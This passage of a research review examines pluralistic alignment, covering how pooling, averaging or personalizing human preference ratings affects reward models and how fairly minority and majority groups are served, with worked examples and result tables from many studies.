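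Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to be less toxic. They repeated the training with the same ratings processed in five different ways. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change from before DPO.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
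| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each response | −0.158 |
| One randomly chosen rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including more perspectives improves safety.

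However, averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every one, even though an average merges the raters into one number, just as a vote does. The advantage over voting therefore doesn't depend on preserving differences between people. More likely, voting did worse because it discards information when three people use a five-point scale. If they choose 1, 2 and 5, the ratings tie and the procedure picks one at random. This would explain why voting did hardly better than choosing one rater at random. The unanimous set did worst partly because it was so small, with roughly 260 responses if the 85 percent figure holds for toxicity.

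All five treatments are forms of pooled training, so none produces a model that answers different people differently. The 53 percent figure therefore compares two ways of setting one standard for everyone. It is a reason not to reduce ratings to votes, but it is little evidence about training on value profiles.

Toxicity is also a narrow measure of what most people want. Ali and colleagues deliberately used models without the usual safety training, which left plenty of toxicity to remove. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scoring on 50 responses and agreed with it 85 percent of the time.

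On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, training on every rating gave a higher score than training on majority votes in four models and a lower score in three. The differences could be due to chance except in Qwen3-14B, which scored 59.4 percent with every rating and 53.3 percent with majority votes. Three of the other models were too weak to begin with to score much above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

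In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on the ratings of one social group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic (by 0.035) than those trained on men's. That is less than half the 0.084 difference between keeping every rating and using a vote, so in this study the method of combining ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did.

### Shared and divided preferences in PAL

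Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, tested one personalized reward model on data where people mostly agree and on data where they are divided. PAL assumes that a few typical sets of preferences, called prototypes, can be combined to describe everyone. In one version, the reward for user i is

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · s_1(x, y) + … + w_iK · s_K(x, y),

where s_k is the score that prototype k gives answer y to prompt x. A user's weights w are never negative and add up to 1. PAL learns the prototypes from everyone's comparisons and the weights from each user's own.

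Suppose one prototype scores a long summary 1 and a short one −1, and the other does the reverse. For a user who weights the two prototypes 0.9 and 0.1, the long summary scores 0.8 and the short one −0.8, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the user will pick the long one 83 percent of the time. A user with equal weights has no preference. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes few comparisons.

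Chen and colleagues used a version of the TL;DR summaries in which the majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority the shorter one. Ordinary DPO predicted 59 percent of choices correctly, and PAL predicted 93 percent. For new users, PAL reached 92 percent with ten comparisons from each. In a similar test with images, where one group liked red tones and the other blue, PAL reached 95 percent and a single reward model reached 75 percent.

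Dong and colleagues used summaries from the same source but with the annotators' real choices, and the best personal method beat the pooled model by only 4 points. The two studies used different models, but most of the difference in gains probably comes from the labels, since the real annotators agreed with one another much more often than the artificial groups did.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on shared preferences using Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between AI-generated images. On test pairs that didn't overlap with earlier training data, PAL predicted people's choices correctly 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for a leading reward model with over 150 times as many trained parameters. PAL could beat that model even with a single prototype, which gives every user the same preferences, so the improvement came from the rest of PAL's design. The result shows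 no sign that modeling differences between people helped or hurt, so it isn't evidence of convergence.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the way researchers collect such data is partly responsible. Strict instructions about what makes an answer good lead labelers to apply the researchers' criteria instead of their own. A personalized model then has few differences between labelers to learn, and learning them can't raise its score on a test built from the same data.

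### What separates the gains from the losses

Much of the difference between these results comes from the starting models. Janus began as a model with no assistant training, and Ali and colleagues began with models that had no safety training, so almost any good data could improve them. Dong and colleagues began with a reward model that was already right on 92 percent of safety pairs, so it could improve only slightly but could get much worse. Studies that report only the change from the starting model mix this effect with the effect of pluralism. Comparing against a pooled model trained from the same starting point removes this effect, and in that comparison both Janus and the separate reward models did better.

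It also matters whether the model can tell whose preference it is learning. A user ID isn't always enough, as the conditional model's failure on P-SOUPS shows. The model has to learn what an ID means from that user's choices. Janus's profiles instead state in words what each user wants, so the model can draw on what it already knows about brevity or expertise.

The losses were largest when the training pairs differed only in matters of taste. Janus's training answers were meant to be correct, clear and safe as well as suited to a user, so each one also taught the model qualities that most people want. The P-SOUPS comparisons taught little about those qualities. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* proposes "bounded personalization", in which shared safety limits stay fixed while other behavior adapts to the user. Developers could do this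 for a reward model by mixing each user's comparisons with others that have an agreed answer, such as pairs in which one response contains a bug or gives dangerous advice.

Such a mixture would also help show whether scores fell because of forgetting or because users prefer different answers from those the benchmark rewards. If separate models trained on P-SOUPS regained the 10 points they lost in safety and the 7 in reasoning, forgetting was the likely cause, and developers could avoid the loss without giving up personalization. If scores on ordinary chat stayed 20 points down while the models still predicted their users' choices well, the remaining loss would reflect a real difference in preferences.

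## How large are the gaps between majority and minority groups, and what does closing them cost?

In experiments with simulated users, a pooled reward model can be 30 to 47 percentage points more accurate for the majority than for a minority. Several methods narrow these gaps while leaving the majority's results about the same. The evidence from real people is more limited, because experiments with real survey answers and ratings compare countries or demographic groups, which don't closely match the division between majority and minority preferences.

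### Why a pooled model fits small groups worst

Suppose 80 percent of people belong to a group that prefers answer X to answer Y 90 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent prefer X only 10 percent of the time. Pooled training learns the overall share, which is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10, or 74 percent. That is 16 points off for the majority and 64 points off for the minority. With two groups, each group's error is the difference between the groups (80 points here) multiplied by the other group's share of the data.

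Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this into a general lower bound. For any group,

distance between the pooled reward and the group's own reward ≥ ε · (1 − η) / (4D).

Here η is the group's share of the data, and D is an upper limit on the size of the reward model's features. The number ε measures how distinct the group is, by how much further its preferences are from a reference group's than any other group's are. With two groups, ε is the difference between them (0.8 in the example), so the bound is four times as large for the minority as for the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a similar bound on how much worse the pooled policy scores on a group's own reward than a policy trained for that group alone.

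Chakraborty and colleagues call their bound an impossibility result. It rules out a single reward function that matches every group's preferences when the groups disagree, but it doesn't rule out a conditioned policy, which can follow a different reward for each group, or a shared policy that treats the minority much better than pooled training does. The bound also uses a demanding standard. If two groups have different ideal policies, every shared policy falls short for at least one of them, including the policy the paper proposes. Some mismatches also do little harm. If one group prefers X 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, the pooled reward misstates how strongly each group prefers X but still ranks X first, as both groups do.

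### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues find the groups by training several reward models with a procedure called expectation-maximization. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts all of that user's choices, retrains each model on the comparisons of its assigned users, and repeats. Developers need to know which choices came from the same person, but they don't need group labels. In a test with two groups of simulated users, the procedure sorted every user correctly after four rounds.

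The next stage trains one policy for everyone by applying the maximin rule to groups:

maximize over policies: the lowest, over all groups, of (the group's average reward) − β · KL.

At each step, training finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy in that group's favor. This requires comparing reward levels between groups, but Shirali and colleagues pointed out that people's choices don't reveal those levels. Which group counts as worst served can therefore depend on an arbitrary feature of how the rewards were fit.

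A small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, shows the method at its best. Eighty percent of the simulated users wanted positive movie reviews, and 20 percent wanted short ones. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short. The max-min model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so their preferences didn't conflict and the majority lost nothing.

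A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and data from the same source as the P-SOUPS comparisons that Dong and colleagues used. GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with opposed preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a pooled reward model predicted 67 percent of the first group's choices and 70 percent of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second 10 to 1, the figures were 72 and 42 percent. Overall accuracy, weighted by group size, is 69 percent in both cases, so measuring only overall accuracy on a representative sample of users would not have revealed the 30-point gap.

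Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 use each group's standard to compare their answers with those of the untrained Tulu2-7B. The table shows the win rates averaged over three pairs of opposed groups.

| Training | First group's win rate | Second group's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first group outnumbers second 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Pooled, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
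| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The max-min policy raised the minority's win rate by 12 points and the majority's by less than 2, compared with pooled training on the lopsided data. Each win rate is based on only 50 prompts, so the majority's gain is well within sampling error. A single policy could please two opposed groups because win rates were measured against the untrained model, which left room for improvements that both groups liked.

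However, the max-min reward models learned from groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where balancing the data alone gave the minority nearly two thirds of its gain. Developers who know which group is small could get much of the benefit by collecting more of its feedback. They would still have to decide whose needs come first. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that choosing feedback to maximize average welfare can leave a group's needs unmet even when the budget would cover everyone's.

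### Gaps that remain when the model knows the group

If the model knows which group is asking, the groups no longer compete for the same answer. Gaps can still arise because some groups have less data or preferences that are harder to learn. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, addressed this case by adding the group's name to the prompt and changing the DPO objective from the average loss to

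the largest, over all groups, of the group's DPO loss.

Each group has a weight. After each training example, the weight of that example's group is multiplied by e raised to a multiple of the example's loss, and then all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A group that the model keeps getting wrong therefore gains influence on training. An adjustment for group size keeps a group from falling behind merely because its examples come up less often.

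Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant of this method on Gemma-2B with survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred response was the country's most common answer and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. Over five training runs, the robust method raised accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in loss between the best-served and worst-served countries. The two worst-served countries appear to be Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most questions of the five, so a shortage of data wasn't the cause. They found that the model had already done worse on those two countries before preference training.

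They acknowledge that minimizing the largest loss can lower average performance. As a remedy, they propose a mixed objective,

(1 − χ) · average loss + χ · largest group loss,

where χ runs from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (fully robust training). They leave open how to choose χ. They also note that the method offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

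Some groups are harder to learn because their answers barely differ from everyone else's. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models with the same budget for each group and tested them on questions where the groups' most common answers differed. After DPO, asking a model to answer for Democrats instead of another political group made it 29 percentage points more likely to pick the Democrats' most common answer. For middle-income people, the difference was 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. A distinctive group loses the most under a single pooled reward, but it may be the easiest to serve once the model is told which group to answer for.

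The way a training algorithm scales rewards can also disadvantage some groups. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, writes several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the batch's average. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this favors dominant preferences because it ignores how high rewards usually are for each kind of user. Their method instead compares each answer's reward with the average of all past rewards for similar users. An answer that scores 0.5 then counts as a success for users whose answers usually score 0.3. On a test of choosing a real user's next movie from four options, accuracy rose from 63.8 to 65.8 percent, and the model kept its general knowledge. Both figures are averages over all users, so they don't show which users gained.

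### Improving minority accuracy without lowering the majority's

Personalized reward models can have the same imbalance. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on two sets of simulated users with 20 training comparisons each. In Personal-LLM, each of 100 users weights ten existing reward models differently, and the minority is the 15 percent whose choices other users agree with least. Of the 500 users in DSP, 60 percent prefer an academic response style, 25 percent prefer a business style, and 5 percent prefer each of three minority styles.

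On Personal-LLM, an ordinary reward model predicted 88 percent of the majority's choices and 57 percent of the minority's. On DSP, the figures were 79 and 31 percent. The DSP minority figure is far below chance because the model had learned to prefer the majority's styles. Conditioning on the user didn't reliably help. Poddar and colleagues' method, which infers a vector for each user, predicted only 50 percent of the minority's choices on Personal-LLM.

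PAFO is designed to help the minority without making the majority worse off (a Pareto improvement). It starts with a personalized reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, which serves as the majority's specialist. It then trains a copy of this model further on each minority's data. Finally, it trains a single model to imitate the specialist for each user's group, matching how strongly that specialist prefers one response to the other. This final model takes the user's ID and past choices as input, but not the user's group.

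| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalized | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalized, minority counts for more | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
| Minority specialists alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

Most of the gap on DSP closed when the model learned about individual users, with almost no loss of accuracy for the majority. PAFO then raised the minority's accuracy by a further 5 points on both DSP and Personal-LLM, and the majority's rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues say that earlier fairness methods trade one group's accuracy for another's. Giving the minority's data more weight did this on DSP, where the majority's accuracy fell by 2 points, but it improved accuracy for both groups on Personal-LLM.

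The Personal-LLM minority has only 15 users, with 300 test comparisons in total. PAFO predicted five more of these correctly than the simpler weighting method did, a difference that could easily be chance.

The minority specialists were much more accurate for the minority than PAFO was, but the majority's accuracy fell by 15 points on Personal-LLM and 29 on DSP. PAFO achieved about a third of the specialists' gain for the minority without that loss. In principle, one model could match each specialist on its own group, since the model receives information about the user. PAFO's remaining shortfall therefore comes from having only a few comparisons per person to learn from, and doesn't show that the groups' interests conflict.

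### One set of answers for many groups

Conflict is harder to avoid when every group must receive the same answers. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) studied this case in *APPA*, using survey questions answered by people in different countries and by demographic groups in the United States. A small model either predicts what share of people would choose each option or ranks the options. The prompt mentions only "a typical group", so the model can't adjust its prediction to any particular group. Each group's score measures how close the prediction comes to that group's own answers.

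Training has to combine these scores into one reward. Giving every group equal weight can leave some groups behind, and using only the lowest score discards what the other groups report. APPA keeps a running average h of each group's past scores and sets the group's weight in proportion to

e^((1 − h) / 0.1).

A group with a running average of 0.7 therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group at 0.8. When the scores are nearly equal, APPA returns to a plain average. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the average over groups, then the worst-served group's score.

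| Test | Equal weights | Lowest score only | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, predicting shares | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Countries, ranking | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| US groups, predicting shares | 0.860, 0.823 | 0.858, 0.828 | 0.872, 0.842 |
| US groups, ranking | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.503, 0.315 |

For countries, APPA improved on equal weights for both the average and the worst-served group in all six comparisons (two tasks with three models each). It did less well on the US ranking task, where the average fell by 0.015 and the worst-served group gained only 0.006. Training on the lowest score alone did not always help the worst-served group. When the model predicted shares for countries, the worst-served country scored slightly lower than under equal weights. But with the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, this approach predicted US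 groups' shares better than APPA, with an average of 0.823 against 0.780.

Some groups' scores can fall even when the average rises. Srewa and colleagues report that some US groups scored higher under equal weights than under APPA, so switching to APPA was not a Pareto improvement. The survey groups are real, but the answers the model had to match were partly artificial. Many countries had answered only some of the questions, so another model, trained on the surveys, predicted each group's answers.

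### Reward models for individual countries

Another option is to give each group its own reward model. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rate chatbot responses, often in conversations about controversial topics. It left out raters from the United States and the United Kingdom, whom it treats as representing majority opinion.

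The method starts from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data and uses it to select comparisons for each country. It discards comparisons on which the global model already agrees with the country's rater, and gives less weight to strong disagreements, on the theory that these are more likely to be errors or extreme views. At the basic setting, a comparison gets a weight of 0.37 if the global model scores the rejected response one point higher than the chosen one, and 0.05 if the difference is three points.

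The table gives the average accuracy of an OpenAssistant reward model across the seven countries. The third column covers only the choices where raters disagreed with the global model. The last column is estimated from the other two.

| Training on the country's data | All choices | Choices that differ from the global model's | Choices that match the global model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
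| All comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% | about 87% |
| Only comparisons the global model gets wrong | 46.9% | 63.0% | about 35% |
| Selected and weighted, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | about 88% |

Training only on the preferences that set a country apart made the model much better at predicting those choices and much worse at predicting all others. This would hurt people in that country, because the global model already predicts most of their preferences. The tuned version avoids the problem partly by keeping comparisons where the global model predicts the rater's choice with low confidence. It beats ordinary training on the country's data by only 1.3 points, but it uses only about 58 percent of the comparisons.

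With Tülu 3, a stronger reward model, the method barely helped: its best version was right 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for the global model. In a further test on survey questions, the OpenAssistant version's average match with national opinion across four countries rose from 83 to 90 percent. However, Oh and colleagues ran this test only on countries where their method had already done well, and even among these, Australia's score fell slightly.

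Country models need not make the majority worse off, because its members can keep using the global model. Oh and colleagues didn't test how well the country models predict the choices of American or British raters.

### Whose opinions existing reward models favor

Reward models don't always serve the smallest groups worst. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) audited seven open reward models from 2023, using 493 US opinion questions answered by people in 60 demographic groups. Yang converted each model's scores for all the possible answers into percentages and compared them with each group's actual answers.

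The models best matched people in the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who listed their political party as "Other" also ranked high. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, but the models differed widely in how well they matched people overall. On the PRISM data, a model's match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

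Part of this pattern may come from how divided each group is. A model that rates two answers about equally gives each one near 50 percent. Its answers are then about 10 percentage points from a group that splits 60 to 40 and 40 points from one that splits 90 to 10, whichever side the groups favor. Even if the model had no political leaning, groups with mixed opinions would look well represented and groups with strong shared views would look poorly represented.

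Yang also tried telling the reward models which group to answer for. This had little effect, and most models matched a group better without the instruction. So describing the user in the prompt won't reliably correct a reward model that hasn't learned to use such descriptions.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared average rewards across demographic groups in eight leading reward models and found significant differences in all of them. The differences were smaller in two models at the top of the RewardBench ranking. This is mild evidence that general quality and fairness between groups can improve together, but a gap in average reward isn't the same as a gap in how well a model predicts each group's choices.

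### How often the majority lost

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. They report that using separate reward models for different kinds of rater cut the gap between groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points, and they conclude that pooled training lets majority preferences dominate. But the group they label "majority" is no larger than the others, so its better result can't be due to its size.

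The baseline is also weak, with an accuracy of 46.9 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. With 971 comparisons and about a quarter held out for testing, each group had only around 80 test comparisons, so a 16-point difference between groups is close to the largest that chance could plausibly produce. The new method raised accuracy to 67.9 percent, which shows that separating contradictory preferences helps but provides little evidence about majorities and minorities.

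The table shows the main results, with each method's baseline first. For Chakraborty and colleagues, the baseline is the lopsided data, and for Zhao and colleagues, it is the personalized reward model.

| Experiment | People | Minority or worst-served group | Majority or average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, three pairs of groups | Simulated | 45.4% → 57.2% | Majority: 55.0% → 56.6% | 10 → −1 points |
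| Zhao and colleagues, Personal-LLM | Simulated | 70.3% → 75.0% | Majority: 89.3% → 91.1% | 19 → 16 points |
| Zhao and colleagues, DSP | Simulated | 69.7% → 74.5% | Majority: 78.4% → 78.7% | 9 → 4 points |
| Ramesh and colleagues, five countries | Real survey answers | Improved | No majority group | Narrowed |
| Srewa and colleagues, countries, predicting shares | Real groups, predicted answers | 0.812 → 0.843 | Average: 0.839 → 0.861 | 0.03 → 0.02 below average |
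| Srewa and colleagues, US groups, ranking | Real groups, predicted answers | 0.309 → 0.315 | Average: 0.518 → 0.503 | 0.21 → 0.19 below average |
| Oh and colleagues, seven countries | Real ratings | 58.6% → 63.4% | Majority not tested | Not measured |
| Gopinadh and colleagues | Simulated, equal groups | 40.3% → 63.5% | No majority group | 16 → 10 points |

Only Chakraborty et al. and Zhao et al. divided people into a majority and a minority by preference. Together they compared five such pairs of groups. The majority's result rose in all five, by 0.3 to 2.4 points, but most of these gains are too small to distinguish from chance, so it is safer to say that the majority's result held steady. It fell by 2 points on one of two datasets when developers simply gave more weight to the minority's data, and it fell heavily only when they trained on the minority's data alone.

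All five comparisons used simulated people whose preferences followed a fixed rule, such as preferring one style. That makes a minority easy to identify and its preferences easy to learn. People in a real country or demographic group disagree with one another, so a method that raises the group's average accuracy may still serve some of its members badly.

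## Does averaging erase what individual profiles require?

Averaging can erase individual preferences, and how to recover them depends on how people differ. Some people need something that others can do without, some want the opposite of what others want, and some want an answer that developers never offered them.

In the college admissions example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, only lower-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant. A sentence about it would barely inconvenience richer students, so one answer could serve everyone fairly well. Averaging removes the sentence because comparisons record how many people prefer an answer without it, not how much the others need it.

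When users' preferences conflict, a model can satisfy everyone only if it has information about who is asking. For example, if half the users want brief answers and half want detailed ones, no single answer will suit both groups.

In the third case, information about individual preferences is lost before any averaging. When a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, a religious user's choice between them doesn't show that she wanted a religious reply, so even a reward model trained only on her choices can't learn that preference.

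### A vector for each user

Poddar and colleagues designed their reward model for cases where people's preferences conflict. Their method infers what a person wants from a few of that person's past choices, whereas a mixture of reward models can fit the population's vote shares without any information about who is asking.

A network called an encoder reads several comparisons by the same user and produces a bell-shaped distribution over vectors z, lists of numbers that summarize the user's tastes. The reward model takes z as an extra input:

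P(user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

Nobody has to label the vectors or sort users into types. Training draws z from the encoder's distribution and adjusts both networks to maximize

average of log P(recorded choice, given z) − KL(encoder's distribution ‖ default distribution).

The first term favors vectors that help predict the user's choices. The second keeps the distribution close to a default shared by all users unless this user's choices justify moving away from it. A wide distribution means the user's vector is still uncertain, so the system can ask the questions that would narrow the distribution most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

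Comparisons don't determine the scale of a user's rewards, so one user's rewards could be much larger than another's and distort the training of a shared policy. In some of the robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the user's own Borda score, which is the average probability that the user would prefer that option to the others.

The researchers also tested the method on language models with simulated users. In one dataset, two users agree about the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagree about the middle two. In the others, each user judges answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the researchers removed pairs of answers on which all users agreed. The table shows how often reward models built on GPT-2 predicted the users' choices correctly.

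| Test | Ordinary reward model | With a user vector |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 100% |
| Pets, only pairs that divide the users | 63.3% | 100% |
| Two users, one quality each | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four users, one quality each | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The ordinary model scored 95 percent across all the pet comparisons, but it had learned only the preferences the two users share and a bias toward the larger group in the data.

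When everyone had the same preferences, the method with the user vector was as accurate as an ordinary reward model. When preferences were divided, it still outperformed the ordinary model after the researchers flipped a quarter of the choices that the encoder saw. However, these simulated users differed in simple ways. When Zhao and colleagues tested the same method on users with more complicated preferences, it predicted the minority's choices no better than guessing.

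### How a correct total can hide reversed groups

In the pet example, the overall score hides a failure on contested pairs. A model can also match a population exactly and be wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical town where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two percentages has no error for the town as a whole but is off by 60 points for each group.

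The error does harm once the model uses what it has learned about the groups. If it answers each person by sampling from the shares it has learned for their group, its answer matches theirs 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 percent, of the time. With the correct shares, the answers would match 68 percent of the time. Personalizing with the wrong shares is therefore worse than ignoring the groups and picking A half the time, which would produce a match 50 percent of the time.

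Testing each group separately would catch the swap, but the same problem can recur inside a group. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that shuffling a model's predictions among people preserves both the average and the spread, even though each person now has someone else's prediction. Only comparing the predictions with each person's own answers detects this. Dividing people into ever smaller groups doesn't fully solve the problem, since small groups may have too few respondents for reliable estimates, as Wu and Bodhwani note.

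### Preferences that the candidate answers can't reveal

The example of the grieving user comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared the variation in people's preferences with the variation in chatbots' answers. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose one of four answers to each. One was the default answer from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had picked the other three to express opposite values and a balance between them.

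The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on individual autonomy ("self-expression"). Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's position was the average of their scores. Then 21 language models answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o placed their answers on the same scales.

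In every country, people's positions centered on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. In English, all 21 models almost always gave answers on the secular, self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring models on both dimensions.

Some of the spread among people is probably chance. Each person saw about 14 prompts on these two dimensions, or around seven on each if they were equally common. Someone who chose at random would typically land about 0.15 from the middle. But chance doesn't explain why every model leans the same way. Since the typical person was near the middle, the models' usual answers may be off-center for the majority as well as minorities.

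This matters for training because developers usually collect candidate answers by sampling a model several times independently. On average across the models, 15 percent of four-sample sets contained a traditional answer and 30 percent contained a survival-oriented one. If every sample had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4 percent, and a developer would need about 23 samples for a 60 percent chance of getting at least one traditional answer.

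Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised coverage to 60 percent for traditional values and 53 percent for survival values. They call the method negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes others of its kind less likely to appear in the set.

One experiment tested whether the choice of candidate answers affects what a model can learn. For prompts from PRISM, a language model judge picked whichever candidate better expressed a chosen value. These choices were then used to steer Llama models in four ways, including DPO, and the judge compared each new model with the original on how well it expressed the value. With independently sampled candidates, the fine-tuned models won only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied candidates from a single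 model, the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The improvement held for all four values, including the two that models already favored.

The judge applied the same preference throughout, so the failure came from the candidates, not from disagreement between annotators. But a win means only that the model moved toward a chosen value, not that people who hold that value liked the answers more or that others liked them less.

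Zhang and colleagues used varied candidate responses to collect Community Alignment, the dataset Wojtowicz and colleagues used to estimate the loss from harm floors. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, which makes individual profiles easier to learn.

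### What a general standard misses when quality is similar

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested whether reward models recognize which of two good answers suits a particular person. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes from a different user, along with about five points that the user wanted the answer to address. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed these points and another that avoided them. Human annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the range of average ratings across the three subject areas.

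| Quality | Answers that address the user's points | Answers that avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94 to 4.99 | 4.55 to 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97 to 4.99 | 4.50 to 4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89 to 4.97 | 4.30 to 4.55 |
| Addresses the user's points | 4.84 to 4.93 | 1.44 to 1.49 |

Ma and colleagues describe the two kinds of answer as equal in general quality and different only in how well they suit the user. This is nearly true, but the rejected answers are also slightly less accurate, relevant and helpful, so a reward model can sometimes pick the right answer on general quality alone.

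The reward models were given the question and the answers but nothing about the user. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67 to 74 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 65 to 71 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, and a model that could decide about half the pairs by a general standard and guessed on the rest would score about 76 percent. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to overlap between what these users wanted and what most people want.

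The remaining errors come largely from missing information, since accuracy was nearly perfect when models were given the user's actual points. Inferring those points from a user's history is much harder. Adding up to ten of the user's earlier questions to the prompt made reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely wishes worked better, and accuracy then matched and often exceeded the level without a profile. Reward models designed for personalization scored only 49 to 68 percent without profiles, but the benchmark has one question per user, which leaves them little to learn from.

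The benchmark mostly measures needs that only some people have. An answer can often meet one user's needs without displeasing another, except by being longer. So the results show that a general standard overlooks many personal needs, but not how often users want opposite things.

### Describing a person's values in words

A developer can represent a person with a short written description instead of a vector. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's ratings and describe the values that might explain them. They then trained a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict the person's other ratings from the description.

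They measured how useful a description was by how much it reduced the prediction loss:

usable information = loss without information about the person − loss with it.

Suppose the loss is 0.60 without any information about the person, 0.50 when the model sees the person's example ratings, and 0.52 when it sees only the written profile. The profile then preserves 0.08 of the 0.10 reduction, or 80 percent. In four large datasets covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, profiles preserved more than 70 percent. This is a share of what the model could learn from the examples, not of all the variation between people, so it could be high even if the examples improved predictions very little.

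Demographic information helped much less. Even with all of a person's recorded attributes, the improvement was small and usually not statistically significant, except on political opinions, where party affiliation was informative.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether a few shared profiles could replace individual ones. For political opinions and toxicity, two profiles preserved more than half of the usable information, and eight worked about as well as a separate profile for each person. For hate speech and moral judgments, a few profiles preserved less. In some areas, a developer might therefore keep most of the predictable differences with a handful of policies. It is unclear whether this applies to chatbot preferences, because the one dataset that covered them was too small for firm conclusions.

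### Recovering a group's views from a pretrained model

A language model may already contain information about different groups' values from pretraining. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to extract it without asking anyone in those groups. Their method starts with survey questions and random answers for a group, such as people in Turkey or US Democrats. It then changes the answers step by step to find the set in which the pretrained model can best predict each answer from the others. The final answers become examples in a chat model's prompt, which the model uses to answer new questions for the group.

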